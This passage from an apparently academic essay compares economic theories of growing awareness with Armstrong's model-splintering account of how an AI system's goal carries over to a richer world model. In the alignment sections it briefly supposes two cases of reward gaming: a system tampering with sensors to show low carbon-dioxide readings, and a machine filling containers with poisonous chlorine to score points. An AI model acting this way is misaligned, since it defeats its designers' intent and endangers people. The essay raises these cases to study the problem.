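The name fits because reversing the process gives ordinary Bayesian learning. If the doctor later learned that neither pill causes addiction, conditioning on this would divide the first four probabilities by 0.8 and restore their original values.

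In a refinement, the old states still cover every possibility, so they keep their probabilities as well as their ratios. When the doctor hears of pill C, the 0.4 for "both A and B work" might split into 0.3 and 0.1, but the two parts must add up to 0.4. A new link works like an expansion. If the doctor had given 0.7 to "only A works" and 0.3 to "neither works", and the two revived states now get 0.2 between them, the old ones fall to 0.56 and 0.24.

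Karni and Vierø do not predict how much probability the new states receive. The new states affect the old states' probabilities only through their total, 0.2, and the even division in the table is one possible choice. They argue that ordinary Bayesian theory has the same limitation, since it doesn't determine a person's initial probabilities.

### What the rule assumes

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. They assume that the person maximises expected utility at each level of awareness, and they make two further assumptions that connect the levels.

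One of these assumptions is that the person ranks lotteries over known consequences the same way before and after the discovery. Suppose a patient is indifferent between a guaranteed partial recovery and an even chance of full recovery or none. If full recovery has a utility of 1 and no recovery 0, then partial recovery has a utility of 0.5. The assumption implies that the patient will still be indifferent after learning about addiction, so these three utilities stay the same, but they do not determine the utility of addiction.

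The other assumption is that a discovery doesn't change the person's preference between two acts that differ only in the old states. For example, one bet offers an even chance of a prize if both pills work, and another offers the same prize for certain if only A works. The doctor is indifferent between them, because $0.5\times0.4=0.2$. Neither bet pays anything in the new states, so the doctor should still be indifferent after the discovery. The new probabilities satisfy this, because $0.5\times0.32=0.16$. If the probability that only A works had dropped to 0.1, the doctor would prefer the bet on both pills. Since the assumption covers every such pair of acts, the ratios between the probabilities of the old states must stay the same.

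The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the rule has to reject one of the argument's assumptions. The assumption about bets is easier to challenge, because it rules out from the start that a new possibility could be evidence about the old ones.

### Counterexamples

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a discovery that does provide such evidence. A person wonders whether tonight's film at the local cinema will be in French or German, and whether it will be a thriller or a comedy. Then it occurs to the person, who speaks both languages poorly, that the dialogue could be easy or difficult. Because the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, the person thinks the dialogue will probably be easy, and associates easy dialogue with thrillers. A thriller therefore seems more likely, relative to a comedy, than it did before.

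Suppose the two genres were equally likely at first. The person then gives easy dialogue a probability of 0.8, and thinks 70% of films with easy dialogue are thrillers, compared with 30% of films without it. The new probability of a thriller is $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3=0.62$, so the ratio of thriller to comedy rises from 1 to about 1.6. This is a pure refinement, so reverse Bayesianism requires both probabilities to stay at 0.5.

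A defender can reply that the person first became aware of the levels of difficulty, which left the ratio unchanged, and soon afterwards drew a conclusion from what they already knew about the owner, which changed it. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, supports this division with the example of a horse race. Someone has carefully estimated the chances of two horses, Speedy and Steady, and hears at the last minute that a third horse is running. They know nothing about the third horse, so they have no reason to change their view of Speedy relative to Steady. Bradley thinks a theory should begin with cases like this one and treat any later inference separately.

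Steele and Stefánsson find the second step artificial, since the person makes no new observation that could explain it. But people often change their minds by noticing how things they already believe fit together, so the step isn't as strange as they suggest. The bigger problem with the reply is that it makes the rule hard to test, because a defender can attribute any change in the ratios to a later inference. Steele and Stefánsson's own conclusion is more useful in practice. They conclude that the ratio between two old possibilities should stay the same when the discovery is not evidence for one over the other.

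Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raised a different problem. A guest is staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. Someone is singing in the shower, and the guest gives a probability of 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob. The guest believes that Bob is the only tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also has a probability of 0.5. Then the guest realises that there might be another tenant. If the ratio of "landlord" to "tenant" stays at 1, both remain at 0.5, since one of the two must be singing. If the ratio of "landlord" to "Bob" also stays at 1, Bob remains at 0.5 too. A guest who follows the rule for both pairs must therefore give a probability of zero to the other tenant singing.

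It seems natural to let the ratio of "landlord" to "tenant" change. The guest might then give 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the other tenant. But Mahtani has a second case with the same structure and the opposite answer. A fair coin is about to be tossed, and a person believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so heads, tails and "lion" each have a probability of 0.5. The person then learns that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads should clearly stay at 0.5, with the lion and Stonehenge sharing the other half. This keeps the ratio of heads to tails, which corresponds to the ratio of "landlord" to "tenant". No rule that uses only the probabilities and the logical relations between the possibilities can give the right answer in both cases.

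Mahtani's solution is that people already have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. A first-time visitor to a large shared house would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while an old friend of Bob's would be astonished. These attitudes could determine how the probabilities change.

Bradley accepts the objection but not the solution. Someone who has never heard of a quetzal might be disposed to accept an even bet that quetzals can fly, just because they habitually accept even bets about unfamiliar things that start with "q". That disposition would not justify a belief about quetzals. Bradley prefers to give the rule an extra input, an *embedding*, which matches each old possibility with its counterpart among the new ones. In the flat case, it matches "Bob, the tenant" with "Bob". In the coin case, it matches "tails, the lion" with "tails", which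 now includes Stonehenge. Once the embedding is fixed, the rule no longer contradicts itself.

This removes the inconsistency, but someone still has to choose the embedding, and Bradley calls for a fuller account of how to do so. *Awareness revision and belief extension* (Roussos 2024) likewise argues that a theory must describe how the possibilities change before it extends the person's beliefs to them.

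### The catch-all

In an expansion, the new possibilities seem to come from nowhere. Some Bayesians deny this. de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, uses the example of someone who has received a book as a present and hasn't unwrapped it. They think it is either a novel or a collection of poems, and have never heard of short stories. Their awareness could grow in several ways:

- **Orthogonal growth:** they realise that the book could be a hardback or a paperback. This divides both old possibilities.
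- **Internal growth:** they realise that poems can be in verse or in prose. This divides only one of them.
- **Lateral growth:** they realise that the book could be a collection of short stories, which is neither a novel nor poems.

Everyone treats orthogonal and internal growth as refinement. Lateral growth looks like expansion, but it can also be refinement if the person's original list had a *catch-all* entry, such as "something other than a novel or poems". When the person hears about short stories, the catch-all splits into "short stories" and "something other than a novel, poems or short stories".

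The usual objection is that nobody can give a catch-all a sensible probability. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon wrote of its "utter intractability". Suppose scientists have two theories, $T_1$ and $T_2$, and some evidence $E$. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(T_1\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid T_1)\,P(T_1)}{P(E\mid T_1)P(T_1)+P(E\mid T_2)P(T_2)+P(E\mid K)P(K)},$$

where $K$ is the catch-all, "some other theory". To calculate $P(E\mid K)$, the scientists would need to know how likely the evidence is under theories that nobody has thought of. They can avoid the problem by comparing $T_1$ with $T_2$, because the denominator is the same for both and cancels out. Many philosophers have therefore concluded that people should have probabilities only for the possibilities they can state, and that the whole list should grow when they think of a new one.

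De Canson replies that people can know a good deal about a catch-all without knowing what is in it. If the book comes from a friend who loves experimental literature, it is probably something less ordinary than a novel or a collection of poems. Physicists who know how many past theories failed have reason to think that the correct theory is one nobody has yet proposed. Possibilities other than the catch-all can be just as obscure. Someone with no training in physics may have heard of supersymmetry and quantum gravity without understanding either any better than "some other theory".

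De Canson also argues that a standard Bayesian must include the catch-all. Anyone who assigns a probability to "a novel or poems" must also assign one to its negation, which is the catch-all. All growth of awareness is therefore refinement, in which the person learns to distinguish possibilities they previously lumped together.

In the book example, the two approaches agree on ratios but not on absolute probabilities. Suppose the person assigns probability 0.5 to a novel, 0.3 to poems and 0.2 to the catch-all. If short stories then receive 0.12, the catch-all falls to 0.08 and the other two probabilities stay the same. Without a catch-all, the person would start with 0.625 for a novel and 0.375 for poems, and giving 0.12 to short stories would reduce these to 0.55 and 0.33. The ratio of novels to poems is 5 to 3 in every case.

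Steele and Stefánsson call the catch-all approach "far more elegant" than their own but reject it. A catch-all is everything outside the possibilities a person can state, so the person would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities to make sense of it. Steele and Stefánsson accept that some people think in terms of "something else", but see no reason why a rational person must. De Canson's argument about probabilities is stronger, since the examples show that a catch-all can be easier to judge than the stated possibilities. It is harder to settle whether everyone has a catch-all, because Steele and Stefánsson want a model to describe how things look to the person, while de Canson starts from a fixed set of everything that is possible.

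Economists have developed a similar idea. Karni and Vierø (2016) modelled people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine. These people have beliefs about how likely a discovery is, and they assign a utility to the unknown consequence, which may not exist.

### Dietrich's theorem and reconceptualization

Refinement and expansion both leave the old possibilities intact, either as single possibilities or as groups of finer ones. A more radical change, which we can call a *reconceptualization*, redraws the boundaries so that an old possibility no longer corresponds exactly to any new possibility or group of them. Karni and Vierø's classification does not include this kind of change. Among economists, Franz Dietrich comes closest to describing it when he writes of states being "reconceived".

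Dietrich distinguishes two ways awareness can be limited. Awareness is *coarse* if a person treats several possibilities as one, and *non-exhaustive* if some possibilities are missing. For example, a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island might think of a tsunami but not of the direction it could come from, or might not think of tsunamis at all. Both limits can apply to outcomes as well as to states. In the model, each of the person's categories is a set of objective states or outcomes, which the modeller can see but the person may not.

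The first illustration in Dietrich's article is a person who reconceptualizes four objective outcomes, numbered 1 to 4. At first, the person puts 1 and 2 in one category and 3 in another, and overlooks 4. Later, the person groups 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The old category {1, 2} has one member in each new category, so no combination of the new categories reproduces it.

Dietrich's main theorem extends a famous result by the statistician Leonard Savage, who had shown that a person whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. Savage assumed that the person's awareness never changes. Dietrich adapted the axioms to changing awareness and proved that a person satisfies them exactly when their choices fit expected utility at every level of awareness and obey three rules:

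1. Utilities of outcomes that survive the change may move to a new scale, as temperatures do between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but not in any other way.
2. Probabilities of events that survive the change keep their ratios.
3. There are enough events, such as the results of repeated coin tosses, whose probabilities never depend on the person's awareness.

The rule for utilities is weaker than Karni and Vierø's, and Dietrich shows that it doesn't always allow a single utility scale across all levels of awareness. Suppose a person passes through three levels, and each pair of levels has some outcomes in common. We can rescale the second level's utilities to match the first's, and the third's to match the second's, but the third's may still not match the first's.

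Dietrich's rule for probabilities is also weaker, because it applies only to events made up of states that are not later divided. In one example, a person treats war between two countries as a single possibility and considers it likely, then divides it into "country 1 attacks" and "country 2 attacks" and finds both unlikely. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the two parts must add up to the old probability of war, while Dietrich's rule allows the total to fall.

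After a reconceptualization, these rules constrain almost nothing. In Dietrich's illustration, only one state and no outcomes survive, so there are no old utilities or probability ratios to preserve, and Dietrich himself calls the rules vacuous here. The modeller can still compare the two sets of categories through the four objective outcomes, but the person has no access to those outcomes. Schipper's model offers a similar outside view, with a lattice of state spaces in which any two have a richer one above them.

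Steele and Stefánsson go further than the economists in one respect. They describe growing awareness as replacing the old set of possibilities with an entirely new one. In their model, a possibility is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every basic proposition the person is aware of, so adding a proposition changes every possibility. But all the old basic propositions remain in use. The filmgoer still has the proposition "the film is a thriller", even if it now has new connections to other propositions. In a reconceptualization, by contrast, it is unclear whether the old proposition still makes sense.

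### Simultaneity before and after relativity

In physics before Einstein, the order of events was absolute. Suppose two lamps stand 300 metres apart on a railway platform and each flashes once. In that physics, either the front lamp flashes first, the rear lamp flashes first, or they flash at the same time, and everyone who measures correctly will agree on which.

In special relativity, the order can depend on the observer's motion. Let $\Delta t$ be the time of the front flash minus the time of the rear flash, as measured on the platform, and let $\Delta x$ be the distance of 300 metres. For a passenger on a train that moves at speed $v$ from the rear lamp towards the front one, the difference is

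$$\Delta t'=\frac{\Delta t-v\,\Delta x/c^2}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. If the lamps flash at the same time on the platform and the train moves at 60% of the speed of light, $\Delta t'$ is about −0.75 microseconds. For the passenger, the front lamp flashed first. For a passenger going the other way at the same speed, the rear lamp did.

Relativity has categories on which all observers agree. Light takes one microsecond to travel between the lamps. If the flashes are at least one microsecond apart as measured on the platform, a signal from the earlier one could have reached the later one, and every observer sees them in the same order. If they are closer together in time, no signal could have travelled between them, and the order depends on the observer. The new categories are "the front flash could have affected the rear one", "the rear flash could have affected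 the front one" and "neither could have affected the other". The old category "at the same time" covers only part of the last new category, and "the front lamp flashes first" covers all of one new category and part of another. Neither old category is a new category or a union of new categories, so this is a reconceptualization.

One could instead keep the old categories by tying them to an observer, so that "at the same time" becomes "at the same time as measured on the platform". This is an embedding in Bradley's sense, and reverse Bayesianism then applies. But "as measured on the train" is physically an equally good embedding, and the two conflict. Suppose someone who believed in absolute time gave probability 0.4 to the front lamp flashing first, 0.3 to the rear lamp flashing first and 0.3 to a tie. If the platform is the standard, these numbers carry over to measurements made there. But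 whenever the front lamp flashes first or ties as measured on the platform, it flashes first as measured on the train, so the probability that it flashes first on the train must be at least $0.4+0.3=0.7$. If the train is the standard, reverse Bayesianism requires that probability to be 0.4.

The conflict hardly matters at ordinary speeds. On a train moving at 30 metres per second, the shift is about a tenth of a trillionth of a second, so any sensible embedding gives practically the same answer. The choice matters only when the speeds or distances are large enough for the difference to be measurable.

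On de Canson's view, a physicist before Einstein could have had a catch-all for everything other than absolute time. Relativity would then be a refinement of this catch-all, and the proposition "the lamps flash at the same absolute time" would keep its old meaning. Steele and Stefánsson consider a similar defence of reverse Bayesianism, in which a claim about the speed of light becomes a different proposition once physicists know about relativity. They reject it as ad hoc, because from the physicists' own point of view the claim is the same as before. Even if the defence succeeds, the physicist keeps only a proposition about absolute time that is almost certainly false, and its old probability doesn't help predict what an observer on the platform or the train will measure.

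## How far model splintering matches awareness growth

Armstrong and the theorists of growing awareness both study someone who moves from one imperfect list of possibilities to another. Neither side appears to have published a comparison. Armstrong came closest in his 2020 post, which mentions the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms, but he did not go on to discuss unawareness. These axioms are a foundation for decision theory that builds preferences from events and doesn't need complete descriptions of the world, and Bradley works in the same tradition. The comparison below is therefore new and rests only on the two sets of definitions.

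### The pieces side by side

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) contains the economic model that most resembles Armstrong's. It replaces the single list of states with many lists, one for each vocabulary. With the three facts "red", "smooth" and "cube", there are eight vocabularies, from the empty one to the one with all three facts. A state makes each fact in its vocabulary true or false. Since each fact can be true, false or missing, there are $3^3=27$ states. Nine of them make "smooth" true, nine make it false, and nine don't contain it. A person who has only states without "smooth" in mind is unaware of smoothness.

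A *projection* links each richer list to a poorer one by dropping the facts the poorer one lacks. For example, "red and smooth" and "red and not smooth" both project to "red". Armstrong's map $q$ does the same when it drops the extra feature that distinguishes helium from carbon dioxide. Both kinds of map must reach every state or environment on the poorer list.

The resemblance extends to goals. Heifetz and colleagues carry an event over to a richer vocabulary by collecting all the richer states that project into it. A refactoring carries over a yes-or-no reward in the same way. If the old reward was 1 for red objects and 0 for the rest, the new reward is 1 in exactly those environments of $E^*_0$ that $q$ maps to a red object.

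Both theories also allow for several agents with different vocabularies. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, the owner of a firm is aware of a possible lawsuit but not of a potential innovation, while a buyer is aware of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. Neither vocabulary contains the other, but a richer vocabulary that includes both possibilities projects to each of them. Armstrong imagines two agents who sort rubes and bleggs, each using two features that the other doesn't use. They agree on every object in training, and only a model with all four features shows where they would disagree.

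| Armstrong's model | Awareness theory | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Features $F$ | Propositions, or acts and consequences, that a person has in mind | A feature can have several values at once, or none |
| Environments $E$ | States | Rewards also depend on environments, whereas utilities usually depend on outcomes |
| Probabilities $Q$ | Degrees of belief | $Q$ can improve in any way, while reverse Bayesianism preserves old ratios |
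| Map $q$ from $E^*_0$ onto $E$ | Projection from a richer to a poorer list of states | $q$ can leave out some new environments, but a projection includes every richer state |
| Environments outside $E^*_0$ | Expansion | These environments may only recombine familiar features |
| Reward $R$ | Utility | A reward expresses what designers want, and a utility describes the agent's own preferences |

The difference between states and outcomes matters even in simple cases, such as the earlier example of a system that must reduce carbon dioxide and discovers that it can tamper with the sensors. In Karni and Vierø's theory, tampering is a new act, and a new act only splits the old states. If the only consequences are "low reading" and "high reading", tampering is one more way to get a low reading, and its utility follows automatically. To represent the problem, an economist would have to include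 the air in the consequences. "Low reading, dirty air" would then be a new consequence, and discovering it would be an expansion. In Armstrong's model, a low reading with dirty air is a new environment from the start, provided the system has a feature for the air.

### Why division alone cannot splinter an exact reward

If a new model only divides old environments into finer ones, every new environment corresponds to an old one, so $E^*_0=E^*$. The rule for a refactoring, $R^*(e^*)=R(q(e^*))$, then determines the reward everywhere, so only one refactoring is possible. For example, if "a container of gas" had a reward of 1, a container of helium and a container of carbon dioxide must each have a reward of 1.

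The same reasoning limits what can happen when the new model does more than divide. If $R^*_1$ and $R^*_2$ are both exact refactorings of $R$, then

$$\{e^*: R^*_1(e^*)\ne R^*_2(e^*)\}\subseteq E^*\setminus E^*_0.$$

Rival versions of an exact reward can disagree only about environments that have no counterpart in the old model. Armstrong also disregards disagreements about environments with zero probability. The rival versions therefore matter only if some environment without a counterpart in the old model now has a positive probability.

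Such a situation can arise in two ways. The old model may have been unable to describe it, as with addiction before the doctor had heard of it. This first case resembles an expansion. Or the system may have been able to describe it but assigned it zero probability, as the factory system did with blue cubes. This second case resembles a new link between a known act and a known consequence, and may involve no growth of awareness.

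An exact reward cannot splinter into rival versions when the mapping from old situations to finer ones is one-to-many, yet a common summary describes splintering as this kind of mapping.

The summary works better for concepts than for situations. Armstrong's slides give "Honour is vital" as a moral conviction of the past. Honour has since split into reputation, personal integrity, chastity and several other ideas, so one old concept has many successors. But these successors conflict only over people who have some of the qualities and lack others, such as an honest person with a bad reputation. If the old concept already determined whether such people had honour, that verdict carries over; otherwise, they lie outside the old domain.

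### What the old model covered

To apply the argument, we have to decide which situations the old model covered. Suppose a supervisor who thinks only in terms of colour encounters a red, furred cube. A projection maps the cube to "red", so in the economic model the change only divides the old possibility, and the cube's reward has to be 1. Armstrong leaves the cube out of $E^*_0$ because the training environment contained only ordinary rubes and bleggs, so the cube's reward remains open. The two approaches differ over whether the old possibility "red" includes everything red or only the red objects in training.

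The wide interpretation suits a supervisor who gave an instruction in words, such as "collect the red objects", while the narrow one suits a system that has received only labelled examples. The distinction between sentences and events in *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) helps to explain why. An event is a set of possibilities, and different sentences can express the same event. If the list of possibilities contains only rubes and bleggs, "this object is red" and "this object is smooth" are true in exactly the same cases. A reward defined on those cases doesn't specify which sentence the supervisor meant. Once the list includes a red, furred cube, the two sentences express different events, and the system needs information about which one the supervisor meant, which the labels did not provide.

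Two discoveries can therefore look identical in awareness theory but affect a goal differently. The system in *Reward splintering for AI design* first adds a feature for whether a person was in a good mood beforehand, and later adds one for smiles. The mood feature improves its predictions, since cheerful people are presumably more likely to click, but only the smile feature gives it reason to doubt that the reward was for clicks.

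Both additions are what de Canson calls orthogonal growth, because each divides "click" and "no click" in two. But the training data include cheerful people who didn't click and gloomy people who did, so the labels already separate mood from clicks. The data contain hardly any smiles without clicks or clicks without smiles, so the labels barely separate those two. This difference comes from correlations in the data, which a classification of awareness growth does not include.

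Sometimes, as with the palladium in the rubes, the ambiguity appears only when a system both adds a feature and extends its model beyond the training objects. Karni and Vierø analyse each kind of discovery separately, and would need to track the two together to detect this ambiguity.

### Unaware or wrongly certain

Giving an event a probability of zero is different from being unaware of it. Holliday distinguishes the two with a symmetry condition, under which a person is aware of an event exactly when they are aware of its negation. The factory system gives "there is a blue cube" a probability of zero and "there is no blue cube" a probability of one. It is aware of both, so finding a blue cube corrects a mistaken belief and adds no new possibility.

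Heifetz and colleagues use a definition that can give the opposite answer. Under it, a person is unaware of an event if they don't know that it has occurred and don't know that they don't know. Holliday objects with the example of an investor who is convinced that a firm is profitable when it is committing fraud. The investor doesn't know that the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and doesn't know that they don't know. The definition therefore makes the investor unaware of the firm's profitability, even though they have thought about it a great deal. A system that wrongly thinks it knows that blue cubes don't exist is in the same position. Holliday's objection is convincing, and overconfidence describes both cases better than unawareness does.

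If splintering comes from wrong certainty, designers can prevent at least some of it with questions during training, but if it comes from unawareness, they have to wait for the discovery of the new concept. A system with features for colour, shape and texture can list blue cubes and red, furred objects before it meets any, and its designers can decide in advance how to reward them. But nobody could have asked about palladium before the system had a concept of it.

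Many cases lie between these two. Steele and Stefánsson discuss one in *Sequential Decision Models and the Test of Time*, a chapter of their book on growing awareness. A conservationist plans to release a moth to eat an invasive prickly pear. She has considered whether the moth will eat it and whether there will be a drought. Finding out about the drought is ordinary learning, because she had already considered it. Then she sees a moth land on a native plant and realises that the moth could itself become a pest. She was familiar with both moths and pests, but had never considered this possibility.

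Steele and Stefánsson count this as awareness growth and put it in the same category as the shift to Einstein's view of space and time. By their standard, the captioned pictures could also qualify if the system had features for smiles and words but had never represented an unsmiling face with the word "happy". Whether a trained classifier represents such combinations is an empirical question. Under this standard, the two theories also overlap more than they would if awareness growth always required a new concept.

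### Approximate matches and natural categories

The proof about division applies to exact refactorings. Armstrong's fuller definition requires only an approximate match with the old reward, so how much two new rewards can disagree depends on how we measure the match. If each new reward must stay within $\varepsilon$ of the old one in every environment, two such rewards can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$, so division alone causes only small disagreements.

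Requiring the rewards to be close only on average is less safe. Suppose a machine earns 1 point for every container of gas it fills, and a finer model later distinguishes the gases. One container in a thousand holds chlorine, which is poisonous. "Count all containers" and "count containers of harmless gas" are both simple, and they differ by an average of only 0.001 points per container. If closeness on average is enough, both are refactorings. But a machine that can choose the gas might fill a thousand containers with chlorine, which would earn 1,000 points under the first reward and 0 under the second. The reward has splintered even though the new model adds no situations outside the old ones.

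The approximate definition arguably handles this case better than the exact one. An exact refactoring must give chlorine the full reward, because the old model made no exception for it. The engineer who chose the original reward probably never thought about chlorine and would want the system to notice the problem.

Splintering by division is also possible because Armstrong requires a refactoring to be natural, and even the only refactoring that exists may be too contrived to count. Armstrong lists Aristotle's natural motions among the concepts that later physics replaced. Aristotle thought that a dropped stone and rising smoke move naturally, while a thrown stone moves because something forced it. In Newton's physics, the dropped and thrown stones obey the same law after they leave the hand, and smoke rises because denser air pushes it up. We could still sort every old example as Aristotle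 did, so a reward for natural motion would have a definite value for each. But that reward would correspond to no simple category in the new physics, and by Armstrong's definition a reward with no natural refactoring has splintered.

The argument therefore shows only that division cannot give an exact reward two conflicting continuations. It does not show that finer models are harmless, because the one continuation may still be unnatural or one that nobody wants.

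### Learning mixed with growing awareness

Reverse Bayesianism preserves the ratios between old probabilities. A model refinement can change them, because it only has to predict the old environments at least as well as before. If the doctor thought "both pills work" was twice as likely as "only A works", and better data made them equally likely, Armstrong would accept the change as a model refinement, while an economist would call it learning.

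Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, proposes a rule that treats awareness growth and learning as separate steps. A patient might have disease A, B or C, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A doctor then explains that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the tests rule out C2. The patient had never heard of the variants, so they have no old probability for C2 to use in Bayes' rule. Piermont first extends the old probabilities to the new distinctions, then conditions on the evidence.

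| | A | B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 for C as a whole | |
| After the extension | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| After ruling out C2 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 0 |

Piermont's rule doesn't determine how the variants share C's probability, so dividing it evenly is one choice among many. But A remains twice as likely as B, because the evidence doesn't rule out any part of either. A goes from twice as likely as C to four times as likely. Under the rule, this change comes from the evidence against C2, and discovering the variants has no effect on the ratio.

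Armstrong's category-theoretic version has two similar steps. First, an intermediate model divides the old environments and preserves their total probabilities, as Piermont's extension does. Then a better $Q$ replaces the intermediate one. The two approaches differ in how they treat environments that correspond to nothing in the old model. In Armstrong's version, such an environment gets probability zero in the intermediate model, and the second step has to raise it. Conditioning on evidence cannot raise a probability of zero, so the second step must sometimes be more than Bayesian learning.

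Piermont's rule applies to fewer cases. It assumes a fixed set of objective states among which the person learns to make finer distinctions, so every discovery is a refinement. An old event with a probability of zero stays at zero unless the person sees evidence that their old beliefs had ruled out, in which case the rule imposes no restrictions. A system that was certain there were no blue cubes and then sees one is in this situation. The rule therefore gives no guidance when a reward becomes ambiguous because an excluded combination now has a positive probability.

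Even an ordinary refinement can leave a person's next beliefs almost unconstrained by their old ones. The filmgoer thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely, then became aware that the dialogue might be easy or difficult. If they now learn that it is easy, this rules out part of "thriller" and part of "comedy", but not all of either. The probability of a thriller can then move from 0.5 to any value, depending on how they extended their beliefs. Piermont calls this kind of evidence a paradigm shift, because it can change the person's view of every possibility they had considered.

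### Utilities that stay fixed

Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery leaves the ranking of old lotteries unchanged, which presupposes that people can still recognise the old consequences. In alignment, recognising them is often the hard part. A rule that old consequences keep their utilities can't be applied to an unsmiling face captioned "happy" until someone has decided which old consequence it is.

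Dietrich assumes less, because his rule for utilities applies only to outcomes that survive unchanged. When an outcome divides, his rules don't limit the utilities of its parts. In one of his examples, a cook forgets to ask how salty a dish will taste. Suppose the cook gave "soup" a utility of 0.9, and after thinking about salt gives 1 to a well-seasoned soup and 0 to an oversalted one. Dietrich's rules allow this. An exact refactoring would require 0.9 for both, so the cook would have to remain indifferent between them.

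Dietrich's treatment is more realistic, and it shows how much the proof about division depends on Armstrong's definition. The old reward has only one exact continuation because the definition rules out valuing the parts differently. If designers may change their minds about a situation once they see it in more detail, division can lead them to revise any part of the goal.

Dietrich can leave this open because the preferences belong to the cook, whose own taste determines how bad an oversalted soup is. A system working towards somebody else's goal cannot use its own utilities to settle the question. It needs evidence about what people would want, which the theory of awareness growth was not meant to provide.

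### When no map leads back

The map $q$ assigns each new environment in $E^*_0$ to exactly one old environment. After a reconceptualization, such a map may not exist. In Dietrich's illustration, a person first has the categories {1, 2} and {3}, and later {1, 3} and {2, 4}. The new category {1, 3} overlaps with both old ones. If the reward was 1 for {1, 2} and 0 for {3}, the definition of a refactoring gives {1, 3} no value, because there is no single old category whose value it could take.

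Armstrong's generalised models can represent this change, since a relation can link {1, 3} to both old categories. They also limit the new probabilities. Suppose {1, 2} had probability 0.6 and {3} had 0.4. The only successor of {3} is {1, 3}, so {1, 3} must have at least 0.4. That leaves {2, 4} with at most the 0.6 from {1, 2}. Dietrich's rules impose no limit here, because neither old category survives.

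However, Armstrong's limit is not obviously correct. The person had overlooked possibility 4 and might discover that it is very likely. A probability of 0.9 for {2, 4} would then be reasonable, but the limit would rule it out unless the person improved $Q$ in a separate step. The relation also does not determine the reward for {1, 3}. A designer could average the old rewards, as de Blanc did for his corridor, but a cautious one might prefer the lower value.

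In other cases there are several possible maps, and they give different rewards. Suppose the reward is 1 if the two lamps on the railway platform flash at the same time, and 0 otherwise. One map from relativity back to the older physics uses time measured on the platform, and another uses time measured on a train passing at 60% of the speed of light. If the flashes are simultaneous on the platform, the reward is 1 under the platform's map and 0 under the train's. Under both maps, the flashes count as a situation that the old model covered. The proof about division assumes a single map, so it doesn't apply to this conflict.

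Armstrong's limits on $E$ make such conflicts less common. The maps nearly agree within the domain of his Newtonian mechanics, so the serious disagreement lies outside it, as it did with the red, furred cube. This defence works for physics because the older theory was nearly right within its limits, but many everyday concepts have no such well-tested domain.

A record of the original examples can sometimes replace a missing map between old and new categories. A system that still has its training pictures can sort them by both sets of categories and find exactly where the two overlap. The pictures then act as a common, more detailed list, like the richer state space that Heifetz and colleagues place above any two vocabularies. This settles how the categories correspond on the old examples, but pictures of a kind that never appeared in training would still need a separate decision.

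### The missing feature and the catch-all

Armstrong accepted that a Bayesian can always describe a discovery in retrospect as a possibility that was there from the start, but thought this description hides the missing feature. De Canson defends a view close to that Bayesian description, that every such discovery divides a catch-all already on the person's list.

If we apply this view to goals, every new situation has a counterpart in the old model, even if it is only "something else". The map $q$ then covers all of $E^*$, and an exact reward can never splinter into rival versions. But the old model must have a reward for "something else", and every unforeseen situation gets that reward. Suppose the factory's supervisor had given 0 to anything that was neither a rube nor a blegg. A stray screw on the conveyor belt and a worker's hand would then both score 0.

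De Canson's argument is about probabilities, and a single number for the catch-all makes more sense for probabilities than for values. People can also estimate how good an unknown discovery is likely to be, as in Karni and Vierø's later model, and this can help them decide whether to explore. But once they have made the discovery, its parts may deserve very different values, and the earlier estimate cannot determine them because it is only an average.

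The catch-all also depends on how we describe the old possibilities. De Canson observes that someone who divides books into "experimental" and "not experimental" could just as easily have used "conventional" and "not conventional". This is a reason to doubt that catch-alls are special when we assign probabilities, and when we specify a goal, it makes the goal ambiguous again. In the factory, every object is initially either red or blue, so a supervisor could give 1 for "red" and 0 for "not red", or 0 for "blue" and 1 for "not blue". The two rules agree on every rube and blegg, but the first gives a green egg 0 and the second gives it 1.

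## Concept extrapolation: carrying a goal into a new model

A system that detects splintering still has to work out what its goal should become. *Concept extrapolation key posts*, a short guide to Armstrong's writing on the subject, describes concept extrapolation as a skill that people have to some degree and that a safe AI would need to a greater degree. The new situation may be so strange that the old concept hardly makes sense, as when someone tries to define human beings in terms of quantum fields. Franklin and colleagues add that the extended concept should keep as much of the old meaning as possible. Doctors did this when they changed the definition of death from a stopped heart to a dead brain, and they would have to do it again if surgeons learned to rebuild brains.

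The task has two stages, generating candidate extensions and choosing among them. Armstrong told AXRP that people tend to focus on the choice, but he considers it a bigger challenge to generate the right candidate.

A reader of *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* asked how concept extrapolation differs from coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's older proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Armstrong replied that Yudkowsky extrapolates the person, and the values follow from that. Concept extrapolation instead carries features from one model to another, so it can begin without knowledge of human psychology.

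### One successor, several, or no settled answer

The Newtonian concept of energy has one clear successor in relativity. Newton's formula for the energy of motion is $\tfrac12mv^2$, and the relativistic formula is $(\gamma-1)mc^2$, where $\gamma=1/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$. At 30 metres per second, the two differ by less than one part in a hundred trillion. At 60% of the speed of light, the first gives $0.18\,mc^2$ and the second $0.25\,mc^2$. An engineer who had set a limit on energy would switch to the new formula. Armstrong thinks physics is unusually easy in this respect, because many old concepts turned out to be approximations of simple new ones. The ancient elements of air and fire are exceptions. They have no real successors, although the old theory's prediction that a stone will sink in a pond still holds.

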